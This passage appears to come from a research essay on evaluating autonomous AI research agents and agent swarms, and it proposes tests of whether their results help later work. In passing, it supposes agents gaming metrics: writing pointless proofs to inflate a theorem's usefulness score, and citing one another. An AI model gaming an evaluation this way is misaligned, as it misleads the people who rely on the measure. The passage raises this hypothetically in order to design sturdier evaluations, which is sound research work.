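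Differences between models explain only part of the contrast. Station used older models, but GPT-6 Astra was one of the two main models in the swarms, and it did not meet all the conditions on any of its 15 follow-up papers. Longer runs don't seem to explain the rest. Lee and colleagues found no sign that an agent did better on the papers it spent longer on, although each of their agents typically worked for a day or less, while the swarms ran for weeks.

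The studies also seem to disagree about how much to organize the agents. Gusev and Bernal Neira spent months building tools to direct agents and concluded that the tools mostly hindered the agents, while Station did better with a supervisor. But Gusev and Bernal Neira's tools made agents wait for people to choose directions and check results, whereas Station's supervisor only keeps agents from changing direction too soon. It may help to limit how often agents change direction without limiting what they work on.

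### Testing whether others can use the results

Each of these evaluations reintroduces a target. The target was the findings of selected papers for Station, and a checklist for the follow-up papers and EurekaBench. Even the swarms' readers need some standard for what is correct, new and useful. A hidden target can't guide the agents during a run, but it can still influence their developers, who may keep whichever version of a system recovers the most findings.

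A result could also be judged by whether it helps with later work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests that an agent could value a theorem by how much it shortens other proofs. For example, a theorem that takes 50 lines to prove and saves 20 lines in each of ten other proofs reduces the total by 150 lines. An agent could inflate this number by writing ten pointless proofs that use the theorem, so the later proofs should come from someone else. Later use may be most helpful for judging new definitions, where Gangloff found that other measures do worst.

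Outside mathematics, the obvious equivalent is to count citations, but a controlled experiment would be better because agents can cite one another and popular topics attract citations whatever their value. One group of researchers would receive the agents' output and a similar group would not, and both would then work on problems chosen only after the agents had finished. If the first group did better, they must have learned something from the output. This test resembles the learnability condition in Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, so a large number of correct results that nobody could understand would score badly.

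The new problems would also be a target, but one the agents could not aim at in advance. The test would miss discoveries that take decades to become useful, and it would be expensive with human researchers. Using agents as the second group would be cheaper, but the test would then measure what is useful to agents. Gusev and Bernal Neira have released their swarms' unedited output as it stood on 25 September 2026, so other groups could already try the test on it.
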